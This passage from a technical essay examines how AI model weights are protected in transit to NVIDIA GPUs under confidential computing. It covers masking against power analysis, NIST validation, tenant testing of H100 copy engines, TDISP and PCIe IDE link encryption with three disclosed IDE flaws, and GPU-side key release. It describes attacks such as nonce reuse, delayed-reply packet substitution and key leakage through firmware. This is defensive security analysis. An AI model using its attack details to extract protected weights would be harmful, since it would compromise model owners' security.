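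A correct circuit can still leak its key through the power it draws, which varies with the bits it handles. *Masking* prevents this by splitting every secret bit *x* into two shares, *a* and *b*, so that *x* = *a* ⊕ *b* and neither share alone reveals anything about *x*.

The difficulty is multiplying two masked bits, *x* = *a* ⊕ *b* and *y* = *c* ⊕ *d*. Their product *xy* is *ac* ⊕ *ad* ⊕ *bc* ⊕ *bd*. The obvious split, with *ac* ⊕ *ad* on one wire and *bc* ⊕ *bd* on another, leaks *y* because *ac* ⊕ *ad* equals *a*·*y*. If *y* is 0, the first wire always carries 0, and if *y* is 1, it carries 1 half the time. An attacker can detect this difference by averaging the power over many runs. Adding a fresh random bit *r* to both sides prevents this. The first wire then carries *ac* ⊕ *ad* ⊕ *r*, which is 1 half the time whatever *y* is, and the two *r*s cancel when the chip combines the shares.

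A masking proof shows that the values on every wire have the same distribution for every secret. It also has to account for signals that arrive at slightly different times, which can make a gate briefly combine values that the designer meant to keep apart. OpenTitan's AES unit uses masking, and its design is public, so outsiders can run these checks on it.

Nobody outside NVIDIA can run either kind of proof on the copy engine. Masking makes an AES circuit considerably larger, and at PCIe speeds it would take a lot of extra chip area, so NVIDIA had a reason to leave masking out. The H100's session keys also last only until the next reset, which limits how many measurements an attacker can collect under one key.

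### What NIST validation tests

NIST, the US standards agency, runs a programme that validates implementations of AES-GCM and other algorithms. A server sends the vendor's implementation a set of keys, nonces and messages, and checks the results. Some messages have altered tags, and the implementation must reject them. The tests catch ordinary mistakes and show that the product follows the standard, but they cover only a sample of inputs and don't examine the design.

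Validation under FIPS 140-3 goes further because an accredited laboratory reviews the whole cryptographic module, including how it manages keys. People carry out this review, and it does not prove that the module is correct.

NIST publishes its certificates in a searchable list. The H100's GSP and copy engines each have AES hardware, and the CVM uses OpenSSL. A certificate for one of these doesn't cover the others. Protecting the weights depends on the copy engines, so it matters whether an NVIDIA certificate covers their AES hardware.

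### What a tenant can test alone

A tenant can run much the same test on a copy engine without NVIDIA's help. The kernel driver in the CVM holds every session key and is open source, so a tenant can build a test program around it.

To test decryption, the program encrypts a known pattern with verified software and has the copy engine decrypt it into GPU memory. A small program on the GPU generates the same pattern and compares it with the decrypted data. This comparison is needed because the tag depends on the ciphertext, so an engine that combined the ciphertext with the wrong keystream could accept the tag and still write the wrong data.

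To test encryption, the GPU program fills memory with a pattern, the copy engine encrypts it, and the CVM compares the ciphertext and tag with its own calculation.

This finds simple faults quickly. AES-256 uses the S-box 224 times per block. If one of the S-box's 256 entries were wrong in every copy in the engine, about 58% of blocks would come out wrong. Even a fault in only one of many copies would show up within a few thousand blocks.

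Ordinary CUDA traffic wouldn't reveal some faults, such as a circuit that miscounts blocks beyond 65,535, because the block number never passes that point in a 517 KB piece. The tenant would need messages longer than about 1 MB to test for this fault.

To test that the engine rejects tampered data, the tenant has to introduce errors deliberately. Flipping each of the tag's 128 bits in turn would show whether the engine ignores any of them. Flipping two bits at a time takes another 8,128 tests and would catch a comparison in which two errors cancel out. The tenant should also replay old messages to check that the engine rejects them. These tests could be slow, because a failed check may shut down the channel and force a restart.

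Like any test suite, this one covers only a tiny fraction of possible inputs, since a day at 10 GB/s reaches about 2⁴⁶ of the 2¹²⁸ possible input blocks under one key. The tenant can't choose the keys, which come from the handshake, and must reset the GPU to get new ones. The tests would almost certainly miss a fault or deliberate backdoor triggered by one particular 128-bit value.

The test cannot verify some properties however long it runs, including that the keys never leave the GPU. Firmware could leak them through a register, the timing of its replies, or the supposedly random numbers it sends during the handshake, and still pass every encryption test.

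The tenant can only partly check that the GPU never repeats a nonce. It gets good evidence for messages that reach the CVM, because a message under an unexpected nonce would fail the tag check. But the GPU could write a second message under the same key and nonce to host memory that the CVM never reads. This could happen by accident, for example if the engine retried an interrupted transfer after the data had changed. The host could then record both versions and combine them, while the CVM would receive only one valid message.

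Every H100 of the same revision has the same copy-engine circuit, so one thorough set of tests by an independent laboratory would inform all customers. The laboratory would have to repeat the firmware-dependent tests after each NVIDIA firmware release.

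## Designs that remove the bounce buffer

NVIDIA uses a bounce buffer because TDX and SEV-SNP stop devices from reading a CVM's private memory. Chip makers have since agreed on a standard way to lift that restriction for a device the CVM trusts. The GPU then reads the weights directly from the CVM's memory, and circuits at the two ends of the link encrypt them in transit. Another approach keeps the restriction and gives the GPU the key to the owner's weight file, so the CPU only handles ciphertext.

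### How a CVM admits a GPU

In the PCIe standard, Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) encrypts packets with AES-GCM in the ports at each end of the link, and the TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) governs how a CVM comes to trust a device. Intel's implementation of both is called TDX Connect, and AMD's is called SEV-TIO.

The CPU vendor's security module, which Linux developers call the TEE security manager (TSM), runs the process. On AMD servers it is firmware on a separate security processor, and on Intel servers it is the TDX module, which runs in a protected mode of the CPU.

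The TSM first opens an SPDM session with the GPU, much as NVIDIA's driver does today, and receives the GPU's certificates and measurements. The host's Linux kernel carries the messages through a mailbox in the GPU's configuration registers. Williams (2025), in *PCIe Link Encryption and Device Authentication*, explains that the kernel can't run the session itself because a CVM will later need a party other than the host to certify the device, and because only one CPU architecture has a published way for an operating system to set encryption keys in the CPU's PCIe port.

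Next the TSM sends the keys to the GPU inside the SPDM session and installs the same keys in the CPU's port. IDE has separate keys for each direction and, within a direction, for writes, read requests and the replies to read requests, which PCIe calls completions. Each kind of packet has its own count, which both ends use to build the nonce. The weights travel in completions because the GPU requests them and the CPU's port replies.

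The GPU's configuration then has to stay fixed. Otherwise, the host could present a correctly configured GPU for checking and redirect the GPU's memory accesses afterwards. *TEE I/O infrastructure*, a set of Linux patches, describes how the CVM asks the device to move from an unlocked state to a locked one, and then to a running one. A locked device reports its configuration, including the address ranges of its registers, which the CVM can check before accepting the device. If the host changes a locked setting, the device must enter an error state and stop exposing the CVM's data.

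Once the device is running, it can access the CVM's memory directly. Its DMA requests pass through the IOMMU, which translates and checks the addresses devices use. The primer *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) explains that the IOMMU normally looks up who owns a page and blocks devices from a CVM's private pages, but under SEV-TIO it lets an admitted device access them. The copy engine can then fetch weights from private memory. The CPU's memory controller decrypts the weights, its PCIe port encrypts them again for the link, and the GPU's port decrypts them, so no CPU core encrypts anything for the link.

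This should also close most of the leaks that Gu and colleagues found, because the queue pointers and completion signals that the host can read today could move into private memory and cross the link encrypted. Gu and colleagues couldn't test this because trusted I/O was disabled or unavailable on their server. The host would still see how much data moves and when, and packet headers usually stay readable so that switches can route them.

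Loading should also be faster. Verma and Drean expect the bounce buffer's overhead to disappear once Linux and other software support TDISP. At the full 55 GB/s of PCIe 5.0, a 70 GB file would cross in 1.3 seconds, against about 7 seconds at 10 GB/s. Few measurements exist. *ACAI* (2023), which presents a design for Arm CPUs, compared direct access with copies that the CPU encrypts in software. The encrypted copies slowed GPU benchmarks by 30 to 188 times. One of the worst slowdowns was in a program named hotspot, which made small, frequent transfers but didn't move the most data. The researchers ran these tests on a simulator, so the ratios are weak evidence of performance on a real server.

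### Where the proofs would have to go

With TDISP, the CVM no longer needs a verified cipher for the link. But TDISP doesn't protect stored data, as *CVM-Store* (2026) points out, so software in the CVM still has to decrypt the weight file before sending it over the link, and that software could be EverCrypt.

The link's security would depend on these parts:

- The IDE circuit in the CPU's port, from Intel or AMD, and the one in the GPU's port, from NVIDIA.
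- The IOMMU and the tables it consults.
- The TSM, which makes the keys and vouches for the device.
- Firmware in the GPU that answers the TSM and enforces the lock.
- The code in the CVM's kernel that locks, checks and accepts the GPU.

Engineers can verify the ciphers in the two ports with the methods that work for any AES circuit. Part of this is easier than for a copy engine, because a PCIe packet carries at most 4 KB and a port can hold it until the tag check passes. Key handling is harder, because at 55 GB/s one key encrypts more than 12 TB, the limit for an attacker's advantage of 2⁻⁵⁰, in less than four minutes. IDE lets both ends load a second set of keys and switch to it during traffic, and a proof has to cover that switch.

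The TSM is the most worrying item on the list. Google's reviewers found a complete break in Intel's TDX module, and Mior attacked the way AMD's security processor sets up SEV-SNP. TDX Connect makes Intel's module bigger. *PCIe Link Encryption Establishment via TDX platform services* (Xu, 2026) describes extensions that let the module run long tasks and pause them when the CPU has more urgent work, which makes its code harder to reason about.

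Most of the new Linux code doesn't need to be proven correct to protect the weights. The pull request for Linux 6.19 added 4,323 lines, but they run on the host, which the CVM doesn't trust anyway. A faulty host driver can prevent the link from being set up, but the host could always do that. The code inside the CVM does need a proof. For AMD, the central file in the patches is 707 lines of C, which is public and small enough for a careful proof.

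With IDE, owners would lose some of the checks they can make today. OpenSSL currently does the encryption inside the CVM, so an owner can see every key, nonce and ciphertext that the CPU produces. IDE keeps the keys in the TSM and the ports, so an owner can't compare the ciphertext with a verified implementation or look for repeated nonces. A laboratory with a PCIe analyser could record the traffic, but without the keys it couldn't check much beyond the format.

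Chip companies often license interface circuits from specialist firms, such as Synopsys, which sells IDE designs. If one of those firms published a proof for its design, the proof would help every chip that used the design unchanged.

### Flaws in the link standard

In December 2025 the PCIe standards body disclosed three flaws in IDE that four Intel employees had found. CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerabilities identified in PCIe Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) protocol specification* (2025) lists them, and AMD's *PCIe Specification Issues* (2025) gives a little more detail on each.

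CVE-2025-9612 is a reordering flaw. PCIe lets some kinds of packet overtake others, so IDE counts each kind separately. The receiving port therefore needs an extra check to detect when a packet of one kind has illegally overtaken a packet of another, and the standard's rules for that check had a gap. An attacker on the link could reorder packets so that the receiver processed stale data.

CVE-2025-9613 involves *late replies*. A device labels each read request, and the reply carries the same label. (PCIe calls the label a tag, but it is unrelated to the AES-GCM tag.) Suppose the GPU requests part of layer 3 under label 7, and an attacker delays the reply until the GPU times out and reuses label 7 for part of layer 9. If the attacker then releases the old reply, the GPU could write layer 3's weights where layer 9's belong. The GCM check passes because the packet is genuine and arrives in its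 proper place in the count.

When the host reassigns a device from one CVM to another, a write from the first CVM's session may still be waiting in a port. Without a complete flush, that write can land in the second CVM's session (CVE-2025-9614).

All three faults are in the rules about when a receiver may accept a packet that decrypts correctly, not in AES-GCM, so a perfect proof of the cipher circuit in both ports would have missed them. They are also mild for someone protecting weights. The first two mainly corrupt data, and Intel (2025) rates all three low severity, at 1.8 out of 10, because an attacker needs privileged access to the host and a complex attack. I would worry about the third, though, because AMD's bulletin lists a loss of confidentiality across trusted domains among its effects.

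PCI-SIG, the standards body, has drafted a change to guard against reordering for versions 6.5 and 7.1 of the standard, and makers of PCIe 5.0 devices can adopt it too. An erratum covers existing designs. Intel published separate guidance for each flaw and named its Xeon 6 processors with performance cores as affected. AMD believed its EPYC 9005 processors might be affected too. CERT lists NVIDIA as not affected but gives no reason. Operating systems may not detect such attacks, so customers have to rely on firmware updates from the hardware makers.

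Tamarin is suited to finding such faults, and Cremers and colleagues have already used it on SPDM, the layer beneath. Their proofs leave out vendor-defined messages, which carry IDE's key programming and TDISP's lock and run requests inside an SPDM session. On the CPU side, *Formal Verification of Secure Encrypted Virtualization* (2026) formally models AMD's SEV under attack by a malicious hypervisor, because the vendors' documentation describes mechanisms without formal guarantees. An analysis of TDISP would have to combine the two approaches and include a host that can delay packets, time out requests and move a device from one CVM to another. TDISP's state machine has only a handful of states, so the model may be smaller than the one for SPDM.

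### Deployment in late 2026

TDISP needs support from the CPU, the device, the host and the CVM's operating system, and in 2026 all four are rarely available together. *CVM-Store*, from October, describes the hardware as "not yet widely commercially available".

Intel's Xeon 6 processors support TDX Connect. In 2025 Intel expected the host software and devices to be ready later that year, and reported that NVIDIA planned support on Blackwell. In December 2025 Intel was still waiting for the first production release, which it expected with version 2.1 of the TDX module. In March 2026 Xu posted 31 Linux patches that only set up link encryption, and called their target of Linux 7.1 "quite aggressive". A reviewer replied to one of the patches around July, so they probably missed that release.

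AMD is further along in Linux. Three vendors had written link-encryption code by the pull request for version 6.19, but only AMD's was merged. *Implement SEV-TIO PCIe TDISP (phase2)* (Kardashevskiy, 2026) added patches in February that let a CVM lock and accept a device and stop forcing the device's traffic through the kernel's bounce buffers. The plan has four phases: link encryption, locking and accepting devices, direct access to memory and registers, and finally device attestation.

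That order gives early users reason to be careful. In Kardashevskiy's description, an administrator writes to one file to lock the device and to another to accept it, then loads the driver. None of these steps checks the device's certificates or measurements. Until the last phase arrives, a CVM could have an encrypted link to a device that nobody has identified, much as can happen today when a tenant sets the GPU's ready bit by hand.

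NVIDIA's Blackwell drivers still used bounce buffers in June 2026. The release notes for a later driver, *Version 595.91.07(Linux)/596.86(Windows)*, mention a timing fix "specifically for bounce-buffer CC modes". The wording suggests that NVIDIA is developing another kind of mode.

NVIDIA's next generation, Vera Rubin, may take a different approach. In its large rack systems, NVIDIA connects its own Vera CPU to the Rubin GPUs over NVLink-C2C, a chip-to-chip link, so IDE on a PCIe port wouldn't protect the weights there. NVIDIA advertises confidential computing across the CPU, the GPU and NVLink on these racks. Because it makes the chips at both ends, it could publish a proof for the entire link, but there would be no second vendor's circuit whose mismatch could reveal a fault. Rubin GPUs in servers with Intel or AMD CPUs would still need PCIe.

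Intel, at least, seems committed to trusted I/O. Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* reported in October 2026 that the company will drop its older SGX technology and expand TDX, with trusted I/O among the additions.

### Giving the file key to the GPU

TDISP leaves plaintext weights in the CVM, where an attacker can read them with a memory interposer or by breaking into the CVM. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's alternative avoids this by letting only the accelerator get the file key.

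The file key could be released to a GPU much as it is to a CVM, except that the GPU would create the key pair and put the public key in its own attestation report. Firmware inside the GPU would unwrap the file key and load it into the decryption hardware. The CPU would read the encrypted weights from disk and pass them to the GPU unchanged.

The H100 already has most of the parts such a design needs. Its GSP can perform a Diffie-Hellman exchange, and SEC2 can decrypt data. Gu and colleagues conclude from NVIDIA's patents that SEC2 is the only engine that can reach the GPU's identity key. Only NVIDIA could add the command that joins these parts. Issue 135 in the public repository for nvtrust, NVIDIA's attestation tools, requests key unwrapping inside the GPU.

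If the encrypted weights went directly to the GPU, the owner would have to prepare a separate file for each GPU layout. Inference software normally splits the weights on the CPU and sends each GPU its share, sometimes converting the numbers to another format first, and a CPU that sees only ciphertext can't do this. The owner can safely send the same file to a thousand servers under one key because the ciphertext is identical each time. But each new version of the model needs a new file key. If the owner fine-tunes the model and encrypts the new version with the old key and nonces, the operator can combine the two files and learn how every weight changed.

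Controlling what the GPU does with the decrypted weights is harder. A GPU runs the programs that the CPU sends and copies data out on the CPU's command. If the CPU side is an ordinary, untrusted host, the operator can let the GPU decrypt the weights and then command it to copy them back to main memory. The copy engine would encrypt that copy, but with a session key that the operator's own driver holds, so the operator could decrypt it. A GPU that accepts the file key therefore still needs a trustworthy CVM to control it, unless it runs only programs the owner has approved.

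Researchers at Microsoft and Graphcore, a British chip company, published IPU Trusted Extensions in 2023. Graphcore's compiler fixes a program's computation and data transfers in advance, so the owner can attest the whole job, and the chip decrypts code and data in its own cryptographic engines. A hardware root of trust on the accelerator controls the run, and the design needs no CPU TEE, even when several parties train a model together. The team built experimental support into Graphcore's GC200 chip and measured less than 5% overhead on standard training jobs using a development board. *Ascend-CC* (2024) proposes a similar design for Huawei's AI processors that encrypts the model and the programs and doesn't trust the host.

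Gu and colleagues observe that designers of other accelerators have more freedom to customise the hardware. GPUs have to run arbitrary programs from many customers, so it would be much harder for NVIDIA to enforce a fixed, approved program.

Fastrack, a 2024 proposal from researchers at the University of Southern California, is less radical and is motivated by performance. It identifies the CPU's decryption and re-encryption of data as one of the main sources of overhead on an H100. Fastrack lets the remote user share a key with the GPU directly, checks tags in parallel, and begins decrypting data while the rest is still crossing the link. The researchers report that this cuts running time by up to 84.6%. Early decryption makes a proof harder, as it does for a copy engine that writes out plaintext before checking the tag.

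In all of these designs, security depends entirely on the accelerator's circuits and firmware, so the CPU needs no verified cipher. The GPU needs proofs for the code that unwraps the key, the circuit that uses it, and whatever stops a program from sending the weights back out. On NVIDIA's hardware, only NVIDIA could supply any of these proofs.

### Decrypting with a CUDA program

An owner could get part of the benefit without NVIDIA's help by decrypting the weights in an ordinary CUDA program. The CVM would send the still-encrypted weight file to the GPU with cudaMemcpy. The program would then decrypt it in the compute protected region, check the tags and leave the plaintext where the inference program expects it.

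GPUs are well suited to this because counter mode handles each 16-byte block separately, so thousands of cores can work at once. They have no AES instructions for programs to use, but programs can use bitslicing instead. Bitslicing puts the first bit of many blocks in one register, the second bit in another and so on, then computes the S-box with logical operations instead of a lookup table. Researchers have reported speeds above 100 GB/s with it on older GPUs, well above the link's bandwidth. Since the program never looks anything up by a secret value, its timing doesn't depend on the key.

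Bitsliced code is also a reasonable target for a proof, because it is a list of logical operations that a tool can check in much the same way as an AES circuit. NVIDIA documents PTX, an intermediate instruction set, but its closed software translates PTX into machine code that NVIDIA documents in less detail. A proof about the PTX would depend on that translation being correct.

The GPU's attestation report doesn't cover CUDA programs, so the owner has to include this one in the CVM's measured disk image. The CVM therefore remains trusted. What changes is the damage that each failure does:

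- cudaMemcpy still encrypts everything with a session key, so the file crosses the link under two layers of encryption. If OpenSSL or the copy engine leaks what it encrypts, the host gets the encrypted weight file, which it already has on disk.
- A bug that lets an outsider read the inference server's memory no longer exposes weights.
- An attacker who controls the CVM can still launch a GPU program that reads the weights, or copy them back.
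- An attacker who can forge messages on the link might replace a program on its way to the GPU, with the same result.

The file key also has to reach the GPU. The simplest way is for the CVM to send it over the link and then erase its own copy, but a break in the link encryption would still expose the key through that one 32-byte message. Until the CVM erases its copy, someone using DDRop to copy its memory could also get the key. Having the GPU program create its own key pair would avoid sending any secret, but ordinary GPU programs have no obvious source of secure random numbers, and a seed from the CVM would have to cross the same link.

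None of this makes loading faster. OpenSSL on the CPU still encrypts every piece, and the copies run at today's speed.

### The paths compared

| | Today's path | TDISP with link encryption | File key in GPU hardware | Decryption by a CUDA program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where plaintext weights appear | CVM memory and GPU memory | CVM memory and GPU memory | GPU memory | GPU memory |
| Code and circuits to trust | OpenSSL, CUDA library, CVM, GPU firmware, copy engine | CVM, TSM, IOMMU, both PCIe ports, GPU firmware | GPU firmware and circuits, plus the CVM unless the GPU restricts its programs | The decryption program, CVM and GPU firmware, with the link encryption as a second layer |
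| Who can inspect it | Anyone for OpenSSL and the kernel driver, NVIDIA for the rest | Anyone for the CVM's kernel, Intel or AMD for the CPU's part, NVIDIA for the GPU's | NVIDIA | Anyone for the decryption program, NVIDIA for its final translation and the GPU |
| Speed of loading | About 10 GB/s per process | Up to about 55 GB/s | Up to about 55 GB/s if the CPU no longer encrypts | As today |

All four designs leave plaintext in GPU memory. *CloakLM* (2026) argues that encrypting high-bandwidth memory would be prohibitively slow because the GPU reads the weights in every pass. NVIDIA does encrypt the external memory of the RTX PRO 6000, so the slowdown isn't always prohibitive, but that card's memory is much slower than an H100's.

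An owner could also combine TDISP with a CUDA decryption program. The GPU would fetch the encrypted file from the CVM's memory at full speed, the ports would encrypt it again in hardware, and the program would decrypt the weights on arrival. Plaintext would never appear in the CVM, and if a flaw in IDE let an attacker read the traffic but not alter it, the attacker would see only ciphertext. The owner would need a Blackwell driver that supports TDISP and would still have to trust the TSM to admit the right GPU.
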